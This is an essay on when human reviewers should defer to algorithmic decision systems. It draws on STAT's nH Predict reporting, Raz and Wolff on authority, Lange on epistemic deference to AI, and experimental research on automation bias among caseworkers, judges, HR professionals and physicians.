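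Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the software for the health news outlet STAT, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT* reproduces their work. They reported on Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, for whom the software predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, another naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help, according to notes from that month. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

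STAT also obtained internal documents showing, according to Ars Technica, that naviHealth told its case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted length, and narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023. On a prediction of 16.6 days, 3% is about twelve hours and 1% is about four. STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, describes this as an overall target, so a case manager could perhaps have offset one long stay with several short ones, which would have shortened other patients' care. Supervisors also told staff to time their progress reviews so that patients could leave on exactly the predicted date, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

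STAT's *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials in Medicare Advantage* (2023) reports that former case managers said they risked discipline, and possibly dismissal, even when their patients met Medicare's criteria for more care. One of them, Lynch, said the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind with her paperwork.

If these accounts are accurate, the company coerced its case managers on almost any of the philosophers' definitions. It wanted to keep them from departing from the prediction, told them so, and attached a consequence that at least one of them says she suffered. Wertheimer's moral baseline also suggests coercion, because a case manager who recommends more care for a patient who meets the criteria is doing the job correctly and ought not to lose it for that. This holds even though employers may set targets and there was waste to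 cut, since nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients as long as they could. The target also puts the most pressure on case managers when the prediction is wrong, which is when a human reviewer is most useful.

UnitedHealth answered that naviHealth does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. The company described it as a guide to the help a patient may need. It said that its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, and that physicians make the final determination before it refuses payment. Even if all of this is true, the target could still have had its effect because, as STAT noted, those physicians review recommendations from case managers who are subject to the target. A physician who is free to reject a recommendation may never hear the doubts that a case manager thought it safer to keep to herself.

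Nobody has tested the evidence at trial. Patients' families sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges both the 1% target and the dismissals, but it cites STAT for these claims, so it is not independent confirmation. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies both allegations without specifying whether the company disputes the target, the discipline or the link between them.

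The court has dismissed all but two claims, both based on contract, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026). In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over records on whether it designed the software to override doctors' clinical judgment, as reported on Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. By September the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs could not yet represent other patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. The court's later *Scheduling Order* (2026) moved one deadline and invited the parties to propose changes to the others, so the trial may be later.

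### Whether software can coerce

One could object that it is a mistake to describe reviewers as coerced by an algorithm such as nH Predict. The software made no threats, and because it has no aims, it cannot meet Nozick's first condition. Anderson notes that his own approach, like Nozick's, treats coercion as something an agent does intentionally.

That is correct about the software, but it does not excuse the employer. Prison walls are not to blame for confinement, but a governor still uses them to hold people. Ződi and Bódig similarly argue that people subject to technological management experience the power of the regulators, owners and managers behind it. At naviHealth, according to former employees, managers set the target and enforced it.

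The system makes such a threat easier to carry out. Without a prediction, a manager can urge staff to keep stays short, but he has to argue each case to show that a stay was too long. Once every patient has a predicted discharge date, he can measure in hours how far each employee departs from those dates and set penalties accordingly.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody meant to restrict the reviewer. A developer may forget to include a "reject" button, or an update may turn a short form into a twenty-minute one. Hildebrandt allows for technical constraints that no one deliberately issued, while Ződi and Bódig object that this leaves out the designers' intentions and responsibilities. When the update arrives, nobody has coerced the reviewer, although it obstructs her as much as a deliberate change would. If she reports the problem and her manager decides to leave the form as it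 is, the delay becomes his choice, and he can no longer blame the software for how few flags she rejects.

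## When following a system's judgment is justified

Suppose the office drops its limit on rejections and repairs the form. The caseworker can now reject any flag, but she still has to decide which ones she should reject. If the scoring system recognises fraud better than she does, trusting her own reading could make the office's decisions worse. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when people should follow an authority, whereas Kojève and Arendt asked what following one is. In *The Problem of Authority*, a 2006 article that revises and defends his theory, Raz describes the problem as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's.

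### Raz's service conception

Raz thought that an authority is legitimate only if it helps its subjects act on reasons they already have. He called this the service conception and built it from three theses.

The first is the dependence thesis: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The caseworker has a reason to suspend payments to people who hide income and a reason to leave everyone else's payments alone. An instruction to suspend a payment should therefore depend on whether the claimant is hiding income, not on how much the office hopes to save this year. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that Raz left some room for an authority's own administrative needs, as long as it acts mainly for its subjects' reasons. Even with that allowance, naviHealth's reported 1% target would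 probably fail the thesis, because it required case managers to match a prediction whether or not the patient needed longer.

Under the normal justification thesis, a person normally has legitimate authority over someone who is likely to comply better with her own reasons by treating that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Whether this condition is met can vary with the person and the subject. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, cites Raz's example of a pharmacologist, who does not need to defer to the law about which drugs are safe but should defer to it in other fields.

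Under the pre-emption thesis, a legitimate directive gives the subject a reason that replaces some of her own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz compared this to a dispute settled by a court, where the loser cannot bring the same arguments again because the judge has already heard them. Placani imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who considers slides harmless should not weigh that opinion against the rule on every visit, because the board has already taken such opinions into account. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) uses the example of a speed limit. A driver who follows it will probably do better in the long run than one who works out a safe speed for herself on each road.

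Raz added an independence condition, which restricts authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. A man at a cooking class may ignore the teacher's instructions, even good ones, because making his own choices is part of living well. The condition gives the caseworker little reason to decide for herself, since claimants would suffer from her mistakes.

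### Wolff and the duty to judge for oneself

Raz's theory also answers Wolff's more radical argument, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), that obedience is incompatible with autonomy. Wolff defined authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, and obedience as doing what someone says because they say it. He argued that anyone with free will and reason has a duty to take responsibility for their actions, which includes trying to find out what they ought to do. They may take advice, provided they judge for themselves whether it is good.

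In Wolff's example, a passenger on a sinking ship follows the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would be dangerous. The passenger is not obeying the captain, since he would follow another passenger's orders if other people were following them. Wolff also contrasted a mathematician, who accepts a colleague's result after seeing that the argument works, with someone listening to an explorer, who has to take the report on trust. He thought people should learn their moral obligations only in the mathematician's way. A caseworker who reads a system's score usually has to take it on trust, like the explorer's report.

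Robert Paul Wolff thought deference was sometimes reasonable. He gave the example of deferring to his doctor, and wondered whether it was ever reasonable not to defer in a world of technical expertise. But he called this forfeiting one's autonomy, and insisted that people who do so remain responsible for their actions. On his view, a caseworker who trusts the system and confirms every flag is still responsible for every suspension.

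Raz agreed that people must act on their own judgment of what they ought to do, but he denied that this means judging every case on its merits. Someone can judge that she will do better on certain matters by following somebody else. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) quotes Raz's claim that "one's ultimate self-reliance is preserved", because one uses one's own judgment to recognise the authority, just as one does in deciding to use a technical device or keep a promise.

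This reply covers only people who have made such a judgment, and Kirby finds that Raz was inconsistent about whether people must make one. In some places he required that subjects be able to form reliable beliefs about who has legitimate authority. His account of how governments may promote good lives seems to need the opposite, since it would give governments authority over citizens who don't believe governments have it. Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose between the two. The stricter version is surely right for a reviewer. Washington's records staff trusted their software without testing it, and their trust would have been no better founded if the software had been correct.

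Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if Raz is right, the conflict between authority and autonomy remains, because one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. The caseworker who defers to the system still decides whom to trust but no longer decides the flooded man's case.

### Ninety per cent against eighty

The case for following a system's judgment over one's own can be strong. Suppose the system flags 100 claims and 90 of the flags are right. A caseworker who judges each claim for herself gets 80% of them right, whether or not the system is right about them. She will then confirm 72 of the 90 correct flags and 2 of the 10 mistaken ones, and disagree with the system about the other 26 claims. The system is right about 18 of those and she is right about 8, so the system is right in about 69% of their disagreements.

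The office gets 90 claims right if a claims reviewer always follows the system, but only 80 if she overrides it whenever they disagree. She would get 80 right without the system, so in that case the office could have saved the cost of it.

Deferring only some of the time does not help. If she deferred in a random half of the disagreements, the office would get 85 claims right. Raz used similar reasoning against giving an authority's view a fixed bonus, such as treating its reasons as 20% stronger than they seem. She would err as rarely as the authority when the bonus led her to agree with it, but as often as before when she still disagreed. So if she has no further information, she should defer every time.

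The case for deferring to the system is stronger if the caseworker tends to make the same mistakes as it does, for instance because both count large deposits as income. She will then be right in a smaller share of their disagreements.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If she rejects all 26 disputed flags, she spares 8 people a wrongful suspension and misses 18 claims that deserved an investigation. If wrongly stopping a payment is more than 2.25 times as bad as missing a fraud, she should reject them all, even though she would be wrong about most of them. Raz's theory can accommodate this because its test is how well people comply with their reasons, and some reasons matter more than others.

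### The letter the system never used

Suppose that for 10 of the 100 flagged claims the caseworker holds a document the system lacks, like the flooded man's insurance letter. On those ten she is right 95% of the time and the system only 60%, but their overall scores are unchanged. The system must then be right on 84 of the other 90, or 93%, so she has even less reason to override it there. If she decides the ten claims herself and defers on the rest, the office gets 9.5 of the ten right on average instead of 6, and its total rises from 90 to 93.5.

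Her overall score of 80% is therefore a poor guide to when she should override the system. She should override it on the kinds of claim that she judges more reliably than it does, even if she is less reliable in general. She would reject only about four flags in a hundred. The manager's old limit of one in twenty would allow this on average, but in roughly one batch in five the documents would justify more rejections than the limit permits.

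Raz's theory can handle experts, because it exempts them from authority in their own field. The caseworker is not an expert on insurance but happens to have the letter. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise" and considers it a serious problem for Raz. In Quigley's example, a government restricts travel between districts during a pandemic, and a woman's sick relative lives a few streets away, across a district line. She knows no epidemiology and does not object to the policy, but she knows something about her case that the people who drew the line did not. To find out whether their authority extends to her case, she has to weigh the reasons that a pre-emptive directive was supposed to replace.

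Raz allowed people to disobey when an error is so clear that they can see it without deliberating. Quigley answers that many errors only raise suspicion. In early 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks would not help the general public but that medical staff needed them. People without medical training could see that something was wrong with this advice, but they had to think to work out what.

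Quigley proposes replacing pre-emptive reasons with a habit of obedience. A commuter drives the same way to work without thinking, but when she sees a construction site she stops to consider her route, and may then take any reason into account. Philosophers call this "intervention control". A caseworker with such a habit would confirm most of the system's flags without much thought, but stop to consider any that looked odd.

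The proposal fits commuters better than reviewers. Commuters can see a construction site, but a caseworker who confirms flags from the summary screen never sees the letter in the file that should interrupt her habit. A reviewer's habit would therefore have to include opening the file. Quigley admits that habits can become too entrenched.

Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, objects more generally that people never need reasons that exclude other reasons when they deliberate. The example partly supports him, because the caseworker could treat both verdicts as evidence. The system's verdict is worth odds of nine to one and hers four to one, so when they conflict the odds favour the system by nine to four, which is the same 69%. On a claim with a document, her odds of nineteen to one outweigh the system's three to two. Weighing gives the right policy in both situations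 without excluding anything. But this requires her to weigh correctly, and Raz worried that people's biases would distort their deliberation. A caseworker who overrates her hunches may do better with a rule that lets her override the system only if she can point to a document.

### Knowing that the system is better

So far the caseworker has known everyone's score, but real caseworkers seldom do. Raz required that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani gives three reasons to doubt that they can. The normal justification thesis may give them reason only to act as if the authority were legitimate, not to believe that it is. They may be unable to compare the value of better decisions with the value of deciding for themselves. And the standard for a better decision may be too vague for them to tell whether the authority meets it.

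Only the last of these is a serious problem in the benefits office. The man with the flooded flat does not care whether the caseworker believes the system or merely goes along with it, and his payment matters more than her independence. But someone has to decide what counts as a right flag before anyone can say that 90% of flags are right. It could be one that uncovers fraud, one that uncovers any undeclared payment, however small, or one that an investigator thought worth opening. The office also learns little about the flags she rejects, because nobody investigates them. Even if the 90% average is correct, it hides the ten claims on which the system's score falls to 60%.

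Raz held that people should inquire more thoroughly when more is at stake. By that standard, a manager's assurance that the system is very accurate is not enough for someone whose click can leave a tenant unable to pay the rent. The office should at least tell her how accurate the system is on each type of claim and which documents it does not use.

### Whether being right gives a right to command

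The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that knowing better does not give anyone authority. Star and Delmas discuss his example of an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner may do well to treat the recording as binding, but the clock has no standing to hold him to account if he goes back to sleep, and Darwall thinks authority requires that standing. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, had already objected that superior intelligence does not give anyone the right to tell other people what to do.

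Raz answered that he was explaining the authority that governments claim over subjects and parents over children, not rights and duties in general. Star and Delmas agree with him. They think intuitions like Darwall's arise because people rarely know what is best for another adult. On their view, if a teacher did know, and her student had good reason to believe it, calling her an authority would no longer seem odd. They would even say the same of the alarm clock.

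Darwall's point is useful for scoring systems, whoever is right about teachers. If the caseworker wrongly rejects a flag, her employer may have a complaint against her, but the system does not. If she confirms a flag that the file shows to be wrong, the claimant has a complaint. She answers to her employer and the claimant, and she can cite the system's accuracy as evidence in her defence. Any order to follow the score comes from her manager. He has standing to give orders, but by Raz's test this one is legitimate only if obeying it helps her treat claimants as she should.

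### Artificial epistemic authorities

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about belief. Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief, arguing that the judgment of a more reliable authority should replace a person's own reasons for a belief. Rico Hauswald (2025) wrote about "artificial epistemic authorities", AI systems that serve as human experts do for their users. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some systems might qualify as authorities because their results are reliably better than the user's, even if they have no beliefs and no intention to inform anyone. Lange asks whether Zagzebski's view should apply to these systems, so that their output would replace the user's own reasons.

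The main argument for following a system's judgment is its track record. In the 90/80 example, mixing in the judgment of a less reliable person lowers accuracy. Lange adds that some systems don't get tired, give more reproducible results than people do, and work without social or economic pressure. However, the companies that build these systems and set targets around them do face such pressure.

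Lange nevertheless rejects the view, because the standard objections to it are stronger when the authority is an AI system. Any authority can overlook something that a layperson knows. A system with an impressive record makes this worse, since users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know, as the caseworker might with the letter. Another objection is that people can become trapped in a community that trusts a bad authority. An AI system gives users fewer signs that something is wrong than a human expert, who may hesitate or contradict himself. The third objection is that a person who gives up her own reasons may get none in return, like a doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features it relied on.

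Lange proposes that an output should count as one reason among the user's others. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

1. the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
2. there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
3. a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
4. the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

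The flooded man's letter is an example of the fourth exception. The user defers in all other situations, so in practice the proposal differs less from Zagzebski's view than it might seem. But it also requires her to keep looking for exceptions. Lange regards this requirement as a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values, and expects it to slow the loss of expertise that comes from always deferring.

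Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for justified deference, which include continuing reliability checks and some way for users to notice exceptions. These conditions concern how people test and deploy a system, so a more capable system does not meet them automatically. But greater capability can weaken the case for the reviewer. Language models, for example, can read an insurer's letter. If the office connected one to its files and tested it properly, the caseworker might no longer know anything about those ten claims that the system did not. The fourth ground would then seldom apply.

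### Accuracy and the person affected

Raz's test concerns the person who follows the authority. The flooded man is not following anyone, but the office still has power over him. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, a paper from 2022, argues that when some people hold power over others, good results are not normally enough to justify it. They must also follow proper procedures, and they must have the right to exercise the power, which in Lazar's account comes from the authorisation of the people subject to it. (Lazar calls this right "authority".)

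Both requirements depend on publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the powerful are meeting them. Lazar imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter constables by a secret computer lottery and keeps no record of the result. One constable tells a passer-by to pick up litter that she did not drop. He cannot show that anybody appointed him, and Lazar doubts that his order gives her any reason to obey.

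For decisions made with software, publicity requires explanations. Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, and whether a slight change in the data would have reversed the result. Lazar cites Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent debt notices to people deemed to have been overpaid benefits. The scheme averaged a person's earnings over a long period, as if they had been constant, and a lawsuit revealed that the government should not have been applying this rule. As with the prison formula in Washington, a clerk who carefully checked each notice against the rule could have found the sums correct.

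Lazar also compares two people who make the same successful choices, one by following horoscopes and the other by understanding why the choices are good. The first person is less self-determining, and Lazar argues that the same is true of a community that leaves its decisions to models nobody can explain.

This argument requires less of the individual caseworker than one might expect. Lazar holds that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and can often meet this duty by explaining the decision system as a whole. An office could publish its rules, data and test results and let the flags take effect without her. But it could not adequately answer the flooded man by saying that the system is right nine times in ten, because that leaves out the rule under which he lost his payment. And if the office puts the caseworker's name on his suspension, people will assume that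 she had reasons for it, so she should be able to give them.

### What is left for the reviewer

If the system is better on ordinary claims, the caseworker should check whether each claim is an exception instead of deciding it again from the beginning. She looks in the file for anything the system did not use and considers whether the office has tested the system on claims of that type. If she finds nothing, she can confirm the flag even though she would have decided otherwise. This is not ratification, because her search could have changed the result. Confirming without looking is ratification even when the system is very good, and in the example the office then makes three or four fewer correct decisions in every hundred.

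Searching every file for evidence the system ignored takes time, and most searches find nothing. An office that knows which documents its system ignores could have a clerk pick out the claims that contain one. If ten claims in a hundred did, the caseworker would review only those ten and have ten times as long for each. The other ninety suspensions would go ahead on the system's judgment, with staff testing a sample from time to time, and the office would have no reason to put the caseworker's name on them.

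## Why reviewers follow a system's output

A caseworker who has searched the file, and knows how well the system performs on that type of claim, has good reason to follow it. But reviewers also follow systems that nobody has tested, and confirm outputs that the documents in front of them contradict. They may regard the system as an authority, fear the consequences of refusing, or not be checking its output. Psychologists first studied such behaviour in aviation and have since run experiments on hiring, bail and medical diagnosis.

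### Whether software can hold authority

Brandom (2015) notes in *The Notion of Authority (A Brief Presentation) by Alexandre Kojève (review)* that Kojève thought a gramophone could not have authority, because the command has to come from a person. If passengers clear a railway platform when they hear a recorded order, they are obeying the station's staff. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who defers to a score is either deferring to the managers who installed the system or wrongly believes that the score itself has authority.

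Weggemans takes the opposite view in his thesis. He defines digital authority as the capacity of a technology to produce output that people accept out of trust and respect, or act as though they did. He agrees that a speed bump cannot have it, because it changes how people drive without giving them anything to believe or follow. But software produces explicit recommendations and instructions. According to experiments he cites, people respond to these as they would to another person, with the computer in mind rather than its programmers.

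One of his examples is a cycling tourist who ended up in a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam. The man saw the red signs and remembered thinking that he was not allowed in, but his navigation app showed a cycle lane. He had no employer to please and no penalty to fear. He seems to have deferred to the software, though he may have thought of Apple as the one directing him, since he blamed the company when a television reporter stopped him.

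Weggemans asks what people actually defer to, whereas Kojève asked who is fit to hold authority. Someone who obeys an impostor in a police uniform is still deferring to him, even though the impostor has no right to give orders. Similarly, a reviewer can treat a score as an authority even if Kojève, and later Himma, were right that only persons can hold authority. She sets aside her own view of the claim whether she is deferring to the score or to the manager who endorsed the system. The difference matters for the remedy, because a manager can withdraw his endorsement more easily than he can change what staff believe about computers.

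### Parking officers and their alerts

Weggemans thinks that digital authority depends on an imbalance, in which the user believes that the system has access to knowledge she lacks or is backed by some power. He traces how this imbalance grew in parking enforcement. Officers on foot once read the meter, or the paper ticket behind the windscreen. When drivers began to register their number plates at a machine or by phone, the paper ticket disappeared and officers had to rely on a handheld computer. Now a scan car reads more than a thousand plates an hour, and an officer handles its alerts at a desk without ever seeing the street.

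The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven calls such a workplace an epistemic niche, where people must decide quickly and can learn little except through the system. Air traffic controllers work in one by necessity, because nobody can judge the altitude of a distant aircraft by eye, whereas the parking officer works in one because of how the city arranged his job. He can still send a colleague on a scooter to find out whether the driver was buying a ticket when the scan car passed, or was dealing with an emergency. But if 3 in every 100 parked cars show no payment, one scan car produces about 30 alerts an hour. That gives the officer two minutes for each, and his colleague can visit only a few of them.

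The officer may therefore dismiss any alert, but he seldom has a reason to dismiss one rather than another. The caseworker is better off because the letter about the flooded flat is in her file. If her office allows her only two minutes a claim, though, she will rarely get as far as the letter. The time limit then leaves her in much the same position as the officer, even though no document has been removed from her file.

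Weggemans argues that a system's authority depends on the backing of the institution as well as a shortage of other information. The institution may require staff to consult the system, give it a title such as "expert" and express confidence in it until objecting feels out of place. He cites research by Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) on software that predicts where crimes will happen. Senior police in Berlin presented using the software as good practice, and their officers felt that resistance was futile, whereas the Amsterdam force told its officers to combine the predictions with their own knowledge.

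The possibility of argument or force also contributes to users following a system's output, as long as neither is actually used. Users assume that there are data and reasons that would convince them, and that a programmer could produce these on request. They may also assume that somebody logs their refusals.

Weggemans's most disturbing case is that of the American cruiser USS Vincennes. In 1988 its crew shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the ship's Aegis weapons system identified it as a military aircraft. According to Weggemans, radar on nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their crews deferred to Aegis because they thought it superior. One crew member later said that the Vincennes "always seemed to have a picture". These crews had contrary evidence on their own screens, so they were not in a niche. They assumed that the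 better system had better grounds. But Aegis's designers had built it for the open sea, and it could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

The idea that authority holds force in reserve fits less well into this account. Weggemans, like Lincoln, would call it authority when an officer confirms alerts only because he fears that his supervisor is counting the ones he dismisses. But for improving the office, it is more useful to treat that officer as someone under pressure.

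### When people refuse

Weggemans gives most weight to what people know. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker when the early-warning system reported five American missiles, with "high reliability". Protocol required him to report an attack, but he reported a malfunction, on what he later called a 50-50 guess. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. He had also helped to develop the system's software, and doubted that it could have completed its 30 levels of verification so quickly. The satellite had detected sunlight on high clouds, not a launch. Unlike Petrov, a parking officer usually has neither independent grounds to doubt a system's output nor inside knowledge of how the system works.

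People also refuse to follow a system when they consider themselves its equal. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a tool that estimated whether defendants would flee or reoffend before trial. Had the judges followed it, 90% of defendants would have gone home without paying bail, but fewer than a third did. In a survey about such tools, fewer than one in ten judges thought the tools predicted future crime better than judges did. Judges learn to value their independence, and Kentucky's Supreme Court had confirmed their discretion in writing. Their refusals were not necessarily good judgments. One researcher found that they overrode the tool's recommendation more often, and imposed harsher conditions, for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

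In Milgram's obedience experiments, 62.5% of participants gave every shock the experimenter demanded when they could hear the supposed victim through the wall. This fell to 40% when the victim was in the same room, and to 10% when two other apparent participants refused to go on. Weggemans expects something similar with software, but says this needs more research. Reviewers may find it easier to suspend a claimant who appears on the screen as a number than one sitting across the desk, and may find it easier to doubt a score when a colleague openly doubts it.

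People are also less willing to rely on a system that makes mistakes early, particularly on easy tasks. Personality predicts little about how much they rely on it.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two resulting kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, as the caseworker does if she confirms the flooded man's flag despite the letter in his file. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not report it. The caseworker might be handling a claim for another purpose and overlook an obviously altered payslip because the claim has a low score.

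Errors of omission and commission also have different causes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, traced errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission to a mixture of ignoring available information and believing that the automated aid had better judgment. A reviewer who commits an error of commission may therefore be deferring to an authority, or may never have looked at the evidence.

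People monitor an automated system less closely when they have other tasks and when its reliability stays constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed both effects in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, with 40 volunteers on a simulated flying task. An automated system monitored the engine gauges while the volunteers steered and managed fuel, and they had to catch any fault it missed. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when its reliability varied. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught failures well in both conditions. If respect for the machine had caused the lapses, they should have continued under the lighter workload.

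*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a later review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military as a problem of how people divide limited attention. A system's good record also encourages this bias. Suppose the caseworker at the benefits office needs five minutes to check a file properly. If the system is right about 90 flags in 100, she finds one mistake for every 50 minutes of checking. If the office improves it until it is right about 99 in 100, she finds one for every 500 minutes, which is more than a working day. She will probably check less, though each mistaken flag still harms a claimant as much as before.

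### Bail, teachers and a child-abuse hotline

Three well-known investigations of decisions about people complicate the idea that reviewers simply do what the system suggests.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to make decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans for home improvements. Only some saw a computer's risk estimate. The estimates improved people's predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the bail task this widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%, and in the loan task it reduced aid by 8.3%.

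This is closer to selective inattention than to deference, because the computer offered the participants no decision to adopt. It only estimated one consideration, which then counted for more than it otherwise would have. Ji (2026) similarly points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a system can shift a person's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility while leaving her the final decision. A caseworker who sees only a fraud score may come to think of the hardship of a wrongful suspension as a side issue.

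Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested automation bias more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, using decisions about teachers' employment in the Netherlands. They compared people who received a prediction from an algorithm with people who received the same prediction from a human expert. Both groups also saw evidence that contradicted the prediction. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, those with the algorithm were no more likely to follow the prediction. A second experiment with 904 participants gave the same result. In that experiment, people also followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, which the researchers call selective adherence. The source of the advice again made no significant difference.

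The selective adherence disappeared in their third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. Dutch authorities had recently caused a scandal by relying on an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that this had made civil servants more wary. The work is therefore not evidence that civil servants follow algorithms selectively. It also gives little support to the idea that software has a special authority, although participants may have deferred to both the software and the human advisers as experts. Selective adherence does not look like deference to authority, because someone who follows advice only when it suits her prejudices is using it to justify them.

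*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault gave them wrong scores for some calls, which the researchers could later compare with the correct ones. Call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike a parking officer at a desk, they had their own information about each family. The result shows that people can keep to their own judgment despite a computer's output and pressure to follow it. But the fault was an accident in one county, and call workers were not randomly assigned to see correct or faulty scores.

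### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

The largest recent experiment with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 528 people act as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict these results from the applicants' characteristics. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and were paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had done.

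Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both advised groups which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model, but they hardly followed the advice. Even when one applicant had a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance, and they earned no more than people without advice. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one. The Commission's design and behavioural research unit, EU Policy Lab (2024), wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and in *Understanding the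 impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) it wrote that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. Both descriptions are accurate, since participants followed both systems equally little.

The advice still affected who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women, but those advised by the fair model did not, and those advised by the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair one did not remove bias over nationality. Small shifts in individual choices reversed the direction of bias across the whole group, so a low rate of compliance does not show that a system is harmless.

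Gaudeul and colleagues call the main pattern algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices as strongly with a model as without one, which fits neither authority nor coercion. But the experiment was a game with small payments, and no manager could punish a refusal. When the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals about their real jobs, they did find pressure. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and complained that they seldom learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

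### Advice from language models

Experiments with language models have found stronger reliance. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job applicants whose CVs were of similar quality, with recommendations from simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. With a system that favoured one race, they chose applicants of that race up to 90% of the time. The task may explain part of the difference from the Joint Research Centre's result. When two CVs are equally good, following the recommendation doesn't mean choosing a weaker applicant, and the CVs give the reviewer no reason to reject it.

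In some conditions, participants leaned towards the recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant. They had not recognised the system as an authority, and nobody was threatening them. Perhaps a suggestion changes where people start looking, whatever they think of its source. A caseworker may sincerely believe that she ignores the score and still read the file differently because of it.

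Doctors are susceptible as well. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. One group saw only correct advice, while the other saw deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the second group scored about 23 percentage points lower on those cases.

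Training was not enough to protect the doctors in the trial, although the trial had no group without AI and so gives no evidence that they would have done better alone. Pressure is an unlikely explanation, because consulting the model was voluntary and nobody penalised them for disagreeing with it. Deference is a good explanation, but they may also have had too little time to check everything.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that the fluent explanations language models attach to their advice make it seem more credible. Explanations in general have mixed effects. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which they sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. This suggests that people rely on the output to save effort. If they were deferring to an authority, an easier check should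 make little difference, because they would see no need to check.

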